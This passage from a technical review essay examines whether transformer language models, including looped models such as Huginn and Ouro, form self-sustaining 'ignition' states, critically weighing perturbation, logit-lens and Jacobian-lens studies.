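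Some apparent repair may also be redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Removing the five main induction heads eliminated only 3.6% of GPT-2 Large's gain from repetition, but up to 63.7% in other models. Other heads may have compensated for the loss or may already have been doing the same work. Lad and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for why deleting a whole layer has only mild effects. They suspect that residual connections let training build many shallow subnetworks whose outputs are combined, so losing one makes little difference even if the others don't change in response.

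### Recovery from disturbed states

Studies that disturb the vectors or the input come closer to testing whether a state is stable than studies that disturb the components. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats the residual stream as a dynamical system, in which the vector moves along a path from layer to layer. It reports that this path showed "self-correcting properties" when perturbed. We would expect this near an attractor, a state that nearby states move towards.

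The study's other findings fit a stable attractor less well. The paths jumped farther at each successive layer, whereas a settling system should take smaller and smaller steps. Some individual components of the vector moved in a way the authors compare to "unstable periodic orbits", and a small push away from an unstable orbit grows. The self-correction could still be real in some directions. To connect it with settled predictions, a researcher would have to show that it restores the margin between two answers, not just the general shape of the path.

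Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced or blanked out some of the numbers. The models often still gave the right answer, though they had never seen a corrupted sequence in training. To find where recovery happened, Garg and Beck restored the undamaged vectors at one position at a time. At the first layer of the larger, ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring clean positions had more effect, and by the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position.

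Most of this looks passive. At the corrupted positions, most of the effect came through the skip connection, which copies the vector past the attention block. Removing half or even all of the attention heads at a single layer left average accuracy close to normal. The undamaged numbers still determined the pattern, so the model could compute the answer from them without restoring any earlier state.

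In pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Garg and Beck moved the final position's vector step by step from its value for the clean prompt to its value for the corrupted one, and compared the change in the output with a straight-line prediction. By the last layer, the prediction error was about six to eight times larger for prompts where the model failed than for those where it recovered. This would make sense if failed prompts had crossed a boundary between two stable regions. However, when they trained a small model on moderately corrupted sequences, the corruption level at which it still reached 50% accuracy rose from 40% to 90%. Its response also became more linear, so the greater robustness did not depend on a sharper switch.

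### Answers that later layers overturn

A model can reach the right answer in an earlier layer and then lose it, which should rarely happen if later layers protect a settled answer. Researchers have known about this since at least 2018, when *Shallow-Deep Networks* described image networks whose internal classifiers got an image right but whose final layer got it wrong, and called this the "destructive effect" of overthinking.

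*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found a similar effect in language models whose prompts contained examples with false labels. Removing the late layers improved accuracy. In GPT-J, an open model, removing only the attention heads in those layers helped almost as much, while removing only the MLP blocks helped much less. Some of the late heads attend to the labels of the earlier examples, so the researchers think these heads copy the false answers.

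The late layers were therefore reading new evidence from the prompt, and the earlier answer did not block it. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, by contrast, the neurons for the winning object inhibit those for its competitors. But the earlier answers may have led by only a small margin, which ordinary addition could overturn. Accuracy alone doesn't show how large the lead was.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet at most layers, linear classifiers could read the count from the models' vectors at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy. The count was harder to recover at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

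Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure how far the probability of the model's answer exceeded that of the right one on prompts where the model was wrong. In Qwen 2.5 3B, which nearly always answered "1", the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention heads added about 9 points and the MLP about 8. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the attention heads almost nothing. The pattern was similar in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

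They conclude that late layers suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed. The evidence shows that the count was present and that the last layers favoured the wrong token, but not that the correct count was ever the top prediction, let alone that it had settled. Choosing only prompts with wrong answers makes late suppression more likely to appear, because the wrong token has to get ahead at some layer. The measure also uses probabilities, so softmax may exaggerate the late changes.

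These reversals are evidence against the idea that layers automatically preserve whichever answer is ahead. They can't be used to measure how often a committed answer fails to hold, because any reversal moves the commitment layer later.

### Removing the evidence and pushing towards the rival

A direct test would combine two interventions just after the commitment layer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Poland, and the model has settled on "Warsaw" at the last position.

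The first intervention removes the evidence. From that layer on, the researcher blocks attention from the last position to all earlier ones, so the model can't retrieve "Poland" again. Blocking attention only to that word would not be enough, because earlier layers may have copied the information to other positions.

The second pushes the state towards a rival. The researcher runs the same prompt with Hungary in place of Poland, then moves the original run's vector at the last position part of the way towards the Hungary run's vector. This is safer than adding an arbitrary "Budapest" direction, because the model produces both endpoints naturally.

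| Intervention | If the answer persists by copying | If it persists by re-reading | If later layers restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | The margin holds | The margin weakens | The margin holds |
| Push towards the rival | The change remains | The margin partly recovers | The margin recovers |
| Do both | The change remains | The change remains | The margin recovers |

Persistence after the evidence is removed is therefore not enough to show that a state sustains itself, since copying predicts it too. The last row is the informative one, because recovery there would have to come from the MLP blocks and whatever attention can still do at the last position, both of which act on the state itself.

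The researcher should also vary the size of the push. A self-sustaining state should recover from small pushes, but switch to "Budapest" and stay there once the push passes some threshold. If the state is only being copied, the final margin should change in proportion to the push. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from changing the vector's length, and using GPT-2 models without layer normalization would remove most of that problem.

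Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment on Claude that resembles the push. While the model read a passage in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for the word for "hello" and the pre-euro currency, it gave "Bonjour" and "Franc". But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The Spanish text was still available to attention, but the model did not use it to correct its wrong answers.

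This is evidence against the state being restored by re-reading, at least for those questions. The strictest version of the experiment would make the swap at only one layer, because repeating it at successive layers would undo any repair. Even if the state recovered, that would show only that it lasts until the end of the forward pass.

### The loop through generated tokens

When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes input for the next pass, which creates a loop. The last layer's output can then affect the first layer, so the argument from missing loops doesn't apply. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be one way a model computes with its workspace. They describe such processing as unbounded in depth but limited in bandwidth at regular intervals.

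A token can carry only a little information from the late layers back to the early ones. A choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits, while the vector used to choose it has 1,024 components in GPT-2 Medium. Attention can still read the stored vectors from earlier positions, but information that reaches a late layer that way can return to an early layer only through a token.

Unlike a single pass, the loop can also split repeated runs of the same prompt into two groups of outcomes, as in the brain experiments. If a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the random draw picks each in about half the runs, and the chosen word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The draw creates this split, so the question is whether the following tokens reinforce it.

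Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, offer some evidence. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models on five benchmarks and looked for the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matched its final one. Between 41 and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step and were used for checking and rephrasing. This suggests that answers often last for a long stretch of text. However, the measure doesn't require the answer to stay the same after that step, so a model that abandoned its answer and later returned to it would also count.

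A model's answer doesn't always last. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes "harmful overthinking", in which a model reaches a correct answer, continues reasoning and ends with a wrong one. According to the paper, if correct answers sustained themselves, every later state would remain correct.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed another way to study maintenance across tokens, based on trace conditioning, in which an animal or a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning seems to require awareness when a gap of a second or two separates the stimuli. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude, using word lists in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, removing the contents that the Jacobian lens picks out impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when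 there was no gap.

This suggests that those contents help link words across a gap. It doesn't show that anything kept the first word active during the gap, because attention could have retrieved it at the end. Checking whether the first word stays readable at every position in the gap would help, as would blocking attention to it once the gap begins.

The same two interventions would work on generated text. A researcher could replace a reasoning model's written answer with its rival, hide the original question, and let the model continue. If the model keeps the rival answer, the written text maintains the answer. If the original answer returns, something else must have preserved it, and the first candidate is the stored vectors from before the change.

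## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Unlike standard transformers, depth-recurrent models (also called looped transformers) apply the same block of layers several times within a forward pass, so the block processes its own output. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer (Dehghani et al., 2019). Developers have recently returned to it because it lets a model do more computation per token without more parameters. If ignition needs activity that feeds back on itself, these models are the natural place to look for it.

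The main example is Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. Its first two layers encode the prompt. A core of four layers then runs as many times as the user chooses, and the last two layers, called the coda, turn the result into a prediction. With 16 iterations of the core, one forward pass applies 68 layers. The core starts from a random vector at each position, and every iteration receives the encoded prompt again (input injection). Ouro, another family of looped models, runs its whole stack of layers four times without input injection. Its training rewards a good prediction at the end of every loop.

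### Fixed points

Let $F$ be the repeated block, $x$ the encoded prompt and $z^r$ the state after $r$ iterations. Then

$$z^{r+1} = F(z^r; x), \qquad z^* = F(z^*; x).$$

A state $z^*$ that satisfies the second equation is a fixed point, so further iterations leave it unchanged. A looped model's prediction can therefore last because the state has stopped changing, whereas a prediction in an ordinary transformer may last only because no later layer happens to change it.

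According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), a useful fixed point should at least attract nearby states and differ from one input to another. A fixed point can meet both requirements and still lack the main features of ignition. For example, the loop $z^{r+1} = 0.5\,z^r + x$ settles at $2x$ from any starting point, and five iterations shrink a disturbance to about 3% of its size. But the response is proportional to the input, so there is no threshold. If $x$ drops to zero, the state halves at every iteration, so it does not sustain itself.

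All-or-none behaviour needs at least two stable states for the same input. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the network could be quiet or reverberating after the stimulus ended. The toy rule that sharpened blends of two countries also has two stable states when it runs as a loop, at shares of 0 and 1, with an unstable point at 0.5.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard condition that rules this out. If every iteration brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, a given input has only one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from any starting state. Convergence in such a loop would therefore be evidence against ignition.

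### Which models converge

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 maths word problems. They compared the state after each iteration with the state after 128 iterations, which they treated as an approximate fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama approached it quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

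Each layer in the repeated block of these models converges to its own fixed point, so the vector settles into a cycle, moving through the same sequence of positions on every iteration. The attention patterns also settle.

Looping alone doesn't produce this convergence. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer looped models with random weights and found that none of the versions without input injection were stable, while most of those with it were. Training also matters. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design at a fixed depth of five iterations and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when the training updates took all five iterations into account, but by at most 2% when they took only the last two.

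In Huginn itself, a token counted as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per iteration. Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of iterations, and a later token could converge before an earlier one. A single "settling depth" for a whole prompt would therefore be misleading.

A looped model can also give useful answers without converging to a fixed point. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a trained model that does this after a set number of iterations. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that too many iterations can make predictions worse, which wouldn't happen if the state were already at a correct fixed point.

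### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's states as it answered short sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 without writing out the steps. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through the model's two coda layers before decoding it. They tracked the average rank of the token the model eventually output, over 100 questions and 16 iterations.

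The rank of the eventual output rose and fell with a period of four layers. Under the logit lens, it was generally high within the core but fell sharply after the core's fourth layer. Under the coda lens, it was high after the fourth layer and low after most others. In one case, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth layer as words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as digits.

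This is a clear read-out artifact. If the commitment layer were computed by applying the logit lens to every layer, it would fall near the end of the pass, because the top token would keep changing even after the loop had settled. Cyclic fixed points would produce this pattern if a given lens could decode the settled states of only some layers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output must work as input to both the next iteration and the coda.

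They avoided the problem by comparing the same layer across iterations. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the final answer ahead. If the model had worked through the sum in steps, the intermediate result should have risen first. (At around the sixth iteration the two swapped order in most examples, which Lu and colleagues leave unexplained.)

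Extra iterations also did little for harder problems. On a set of maths word problems, again without written working, accuracy rose from 3.1% with four iterations to 4.9% with 32, and didn't improve further with up to 256. Early convergence could explain this result, but so could the model being too weak for the task.

### The Ignition Index across iterations

Rahbar predicted that Huginn would have the highest Ignition Index of all his models, because its loop resembles the reverberation in the workspace theory. But Huginn's mean slope over depth was 111.0, below the average of 130.0 for standard transformers. When he repeated the analysis over the iterations of the core, he got 234.8. He concludes that recurrence does amplify ignition, but only along the "appropriate" axis.

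He chose that axis after seeing the first result, so the second result can't confirm the prediction. A fair test would choose the axis in advance and measure a different looped model, such as Ouro.

The slope of 234.8, like those for ordinary models, is too steep to measure, since it implies a transition 0.02 iterations wide. The two axes differed most on a grammar task where the slope was 44.9 over depth and 299.9 over iterations, just below the cap of 300. Huginn is the only model missing from the shuffled-label control, because the job ran out of time.

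The two axes may not be distinct. According to an appendix, each iteration is plotted as a "pseudo-layer" in the curve for Huginn, which also includes points for the layers before and after the core. At the default 32 iterations, 32 of the curve's 36 points are iterations. If Rahbar built the depth curve this way, both slopes come from mostly the same data.

### Commitment in a small reasoning model

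Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, asked whether an abrupt commitment in a looped model is real or an artifact of decoding. He trained his own copy of the model published by Kohli and colleagues. The copy has 30 million parameters and repeats a block of four layers, and it learned 2,000 made-up facts about 200 entities. Each question requires following a chain of up to ten facts, such as finding the entity related to one entity and then the entity related to that one.

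Let $m_r$ be the score of the correct answer after iteration $r$ minus the score of its strongest rival. He defines the moment of commitment as the first iteration at which the correct answer ranks first:

$$r^* = \min\{r : m_r > 0\}.$$

Unlike the commitment layer, this measure depends on the correct answer and doesn't require that answer to stay on top. He checked separately whether it did, and it later lost the top place on at most 7% of questions at any chain length. The median rose with chain length, from one iteration for chains of one or two facts to two for three to five, three for six to eight, and four for nine or ten.

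Of 340 test questions, 274 had an iteration before commitment to compare with. On nearly all the others, the answer ranked first after the first iteration. For chains of three or more facts, the median margin was between −0.4 and −2.7 before commitment and between 5.9 and 8.5 after it. A move from −1 to +6 takes the correct answer from about a third as probable as its rival to about 400 times as probable.

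The margin itself jumped, so softmax can't have caused the abruptness. This is the first of the four tests for a read-out artifact, and no other study discussed so far has run it as directly on individual predictions. However, each iteration contains four layers, so a rise spread over all four would look like a single step.

Lam-Muir also needed to show that jumps this large aren't normal for the model. He compared the 274 commitments with two groups of other steps:

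- All 5,040 steps that weren't commitments. After allowing for the starting margin, the iteration and the chain length, 268 of the 274 commitments were larger than 90% of these steps. But his counts imply that 4,826 of the steps came after commitment, when the state had nearly stopped turning, so this baseline is easy to beat.
- The 71 steps that started from a similar margin but didn't cross zero. The median change at commitment was 7.96, and 90% of the near-threshold changes were below 3.15. About 96% of commitments exceeded that level. All 71 steps came from chains of six or more facts, because shorter chains commit too soon to spend a step near the threshold.

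The second comparison is better but still biased by the definition of a commitment. A step that starts with the margin 1 below zero and gains more than 1 counts as a commitment, so the near-threshold group can't contain large gains. Lam-Muir acknowledges that he couldn't build a closely matched baseline, because the starting margin almost determines whether a step is a commitment. The stronger evidence is how far above zero the margin lands. If it had been climbing by 1 or 2 per iteration, it would have landed just above zero.

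### A settled direction and a growing vector

After commitment, the vector's direction settled but its length kept growing. The normalized vector turned by 52.9 degrees at commitment, and the turns shrank to 1.2 degrees by the eighth iteration. About 96% of each later step (by squared length) pointed along the vector's existing direction. Normalization removes that part, so that part changed the scores by less than 0.00001 in at least 90% of cases. The small perpendicular part changed them by about 0.18. Lam-Muir describes this as the part of the state that matters to the read-out entering a stable basin while the rest keeps growing.

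"Stable" here means that the direction stopped changing. The vector's length never settles, so the state isn't strictly at a fixed point. He didn't perturb the state to see whether it returned, so the result doesn't show that the basin restores a disturbed answer. It is still better evidence than a settled prediction in an ordinary transformer, because the same block kept acting on the vector and could have turned it again.

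The jump was much clearer in the margin than in the vector as a whole. At commitment, the normalized vector's direction changed 1.46 times as much as in the steps before. Lam-Muir had set a minimum of 1.5 in advance, so he reports this claim as not confirmed. He also withdrew an earlier finding that the state slows down at commitment, after discovering that the apparent slowdown reflected changes in the vector's length.

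### What it means for ignition to be at the read-out

Lam-Muir argues that the model combines the facts "silently" and that the commitment appears only at the interface where the unembedding turns a state into a word. He rejects the explanation that the paper's title could suggest, that softmax or ranking makes a gradual process look sudden. He reports that the intermediate entities in a chain never became readable through the unembedding, at any iteration or chain length, and therefore sees no sign of a workspace that broadcasts each step.

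The distinction is less clear than this wording implies. The unembedding is a fixed matrix, so the margin can jump only if the normalized vector moves in the direction that separates the answer from the alternatives. The event is therefore in the state as much as at the read-out. He hasn't shown whether the answer was present earlier in a form that the unembedding can't decode. A classifier trained on the states at each iteration would test this, and it might also find the intermediate entities. He also hasn't tested whether the model uses the event, though he proposes forcing an output just before and just after it.

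One small model can show that a large jump in the margin is possible in a looped transformer, but not how common such jumps are. Lam-Muir reproduced the timing of commitment in a second training run, but with the same random seed, and the results about the vector's direction come from only one run. The model never saw ordinary text, so it can't have learned the abrupt commitment from human writing, but the commitment also may not resemble next-word prediction in a large language model. During training, the settled behaviour appeared only after the model had become competent, so correct answers don't depend on it.

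The study also varied chain length, not input strength. A difficult question with a clear prompt isn't a faint stimulus, so the delay for longer chains is not evidence for or against an input-strength threshold.

### The Jacobian lens on looped models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeats Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Ouro 2.6B and Huginn, with the 64-layer Qwen 3.6 27B as the ordinary model for comparison. The researchers first had to repair the lens.

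When the researchers aimed the lens at Ouro's final state, as on an ordinary model, it gave mostly punctuation for the first three loops. The states still held content. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they contained "Italy" in both the second and third loops, but a lens fitted from one loop to the next lost the concept. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop directly decodable, and the researchers conclude that the next loop has to work the concept out again from that state. On Huginn, the lens worked only across about two iterations.

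They solved this by fitting separate lenses aimed at the end of each loop or iteration, but this introduced another artifact. With four widely spaced targets on Huginn, the amount of readable content seemed to grow steadily with depth, whereas with a target at every iteration it stayed nearly flat through the middle of the loop.

A workspace band appears in each loop of Ouro, at roughly layers 24 to 40 of 48. Huginn has no comparable band. Its readable concepts are about equally common through most of the loop, then become more than twice as common in the last stretch, which includes the coda. In both models, predictions settle later for harder questions. For an easy question about the Eiffel Tower, Ouro ranked "Paris" first by the end of loop 1, but for a harder question, "Italy" didn't appear until loop 2.

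### Cutting off the input

Huginn at first seems to be a good example of maintenance. When it is asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is readable by the second or third iteration and stays readable through all 16. To test what kept it readable, the researchers changed the encoded prompt that each iteration receives.

Removing the encoded prompt from the eighth iteration on caused the answer's median rank to fall from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. Reducing the prompt's strength to a quarter also destroyed the output, but reducing it to three quarters did little harm. A missing prompt is unlike anything in the model's training, so the collapse could be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

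Their other experiment avoids this problem because it uses a normal input. Partway through, they replaced the encoded prompt with that of a similar question. In all 30 trials, the final output switched to the new question's answer. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one was near the top within about four. A loop with one attracting fixed point per prompt would behave this way. The answer lasted because the input kept regenerating it, not because the activity could outlast its stimulus.

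Ouro has no input injection, and it does undo some disturbances. When the researchers swapped one concept for another in loop 2 alone, the answer changed to match in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when they made the swap in loops 2 to 4. In the loop-2 trials where the swap failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 and then fell to 44, and the original returned to first place. The researchers think later loops recompute the answer by re-reading the context, although the recovery resembles a state that restores itself. The recovery was also limited. Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers when they removed one concept's direction in loop 2, but only 6 when they removed ten directions.

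### A threshold without a loop

The study also includes a version of Gurnee and colleagues' ignition test, and the results are evidence against the idea that loops sharpen a threshold. The widths below use the same scale as Claude's, where 0.8 means a proportional response.

| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the layers run | 64 layers, once each | 48 layers, 4 times | 4 core layers, 16 times |
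| Transition width | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Models' answers that changed after a concept swap | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Injected concepts that the model named first | none | 31% | none |

The ordinary transformer has by far the sharpest transition, while Huginn's response is almost proportional to the input. (The paper's summary table lists no transition for Huginn within the range where the lens works, but the fuller table gives 0.76.) Huginn may therefore settle quickly across iterations while responding gradually to input strength, the combination that the Ignition Index can't distinguish from ignition.

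The comparison doesn't show that looping makes thresholds less sharp, because Qwen has about eight to ten times as many parameters as the looped models, and larger models had sharper boundaries in Janiak and colleagues' experiments too. Further training can also change the width, which was 0.20 in a version of Ouro trained on reasoning. In both versions of Ouro, a scrambled control gave narrower transitions (0.24 and 0.12) than the real test, so it's unclear what this measure captures in looped models.

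### Consequences for ordinary transformers

These results make it harder to infer that a stable prediction sustains itself. Even in Huginn, which repeatedly applies the same weights to their own output, an answer persisted only while the model kept receiving the prompt. An ordinary transformer can also re-read its prompt, so a top word that stays the same through the last layers is even weaker evidence that the prediction sustains itself.

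Looped models don't show whether ordinary transformers lack self-sustaining states, because convergence in a looped model comes from repeating one function, whereas the layers of an ordinary model compute different functions. The released models also can't show which design feature matters, because Ouro and Huginn differ in input injection, training and how much of the model they repeat. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* calls for training small models that differ in only one of these features.

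Huginn allows one test that an ordinary transformer doesn't. Its core starts from a random vector, so the same prompt can follow a different path each time, much as the same faint vowel did in a listener's brain. The researchers fixed the random seed to make their runs identical. Without a fixed seed, they could run Huginn hundreds of times on one borderline blend of two countries. If the state has a single fixed point for that blend, every run should end in about the same place, whereas if it has two, some runs should end at one country and some at the other.
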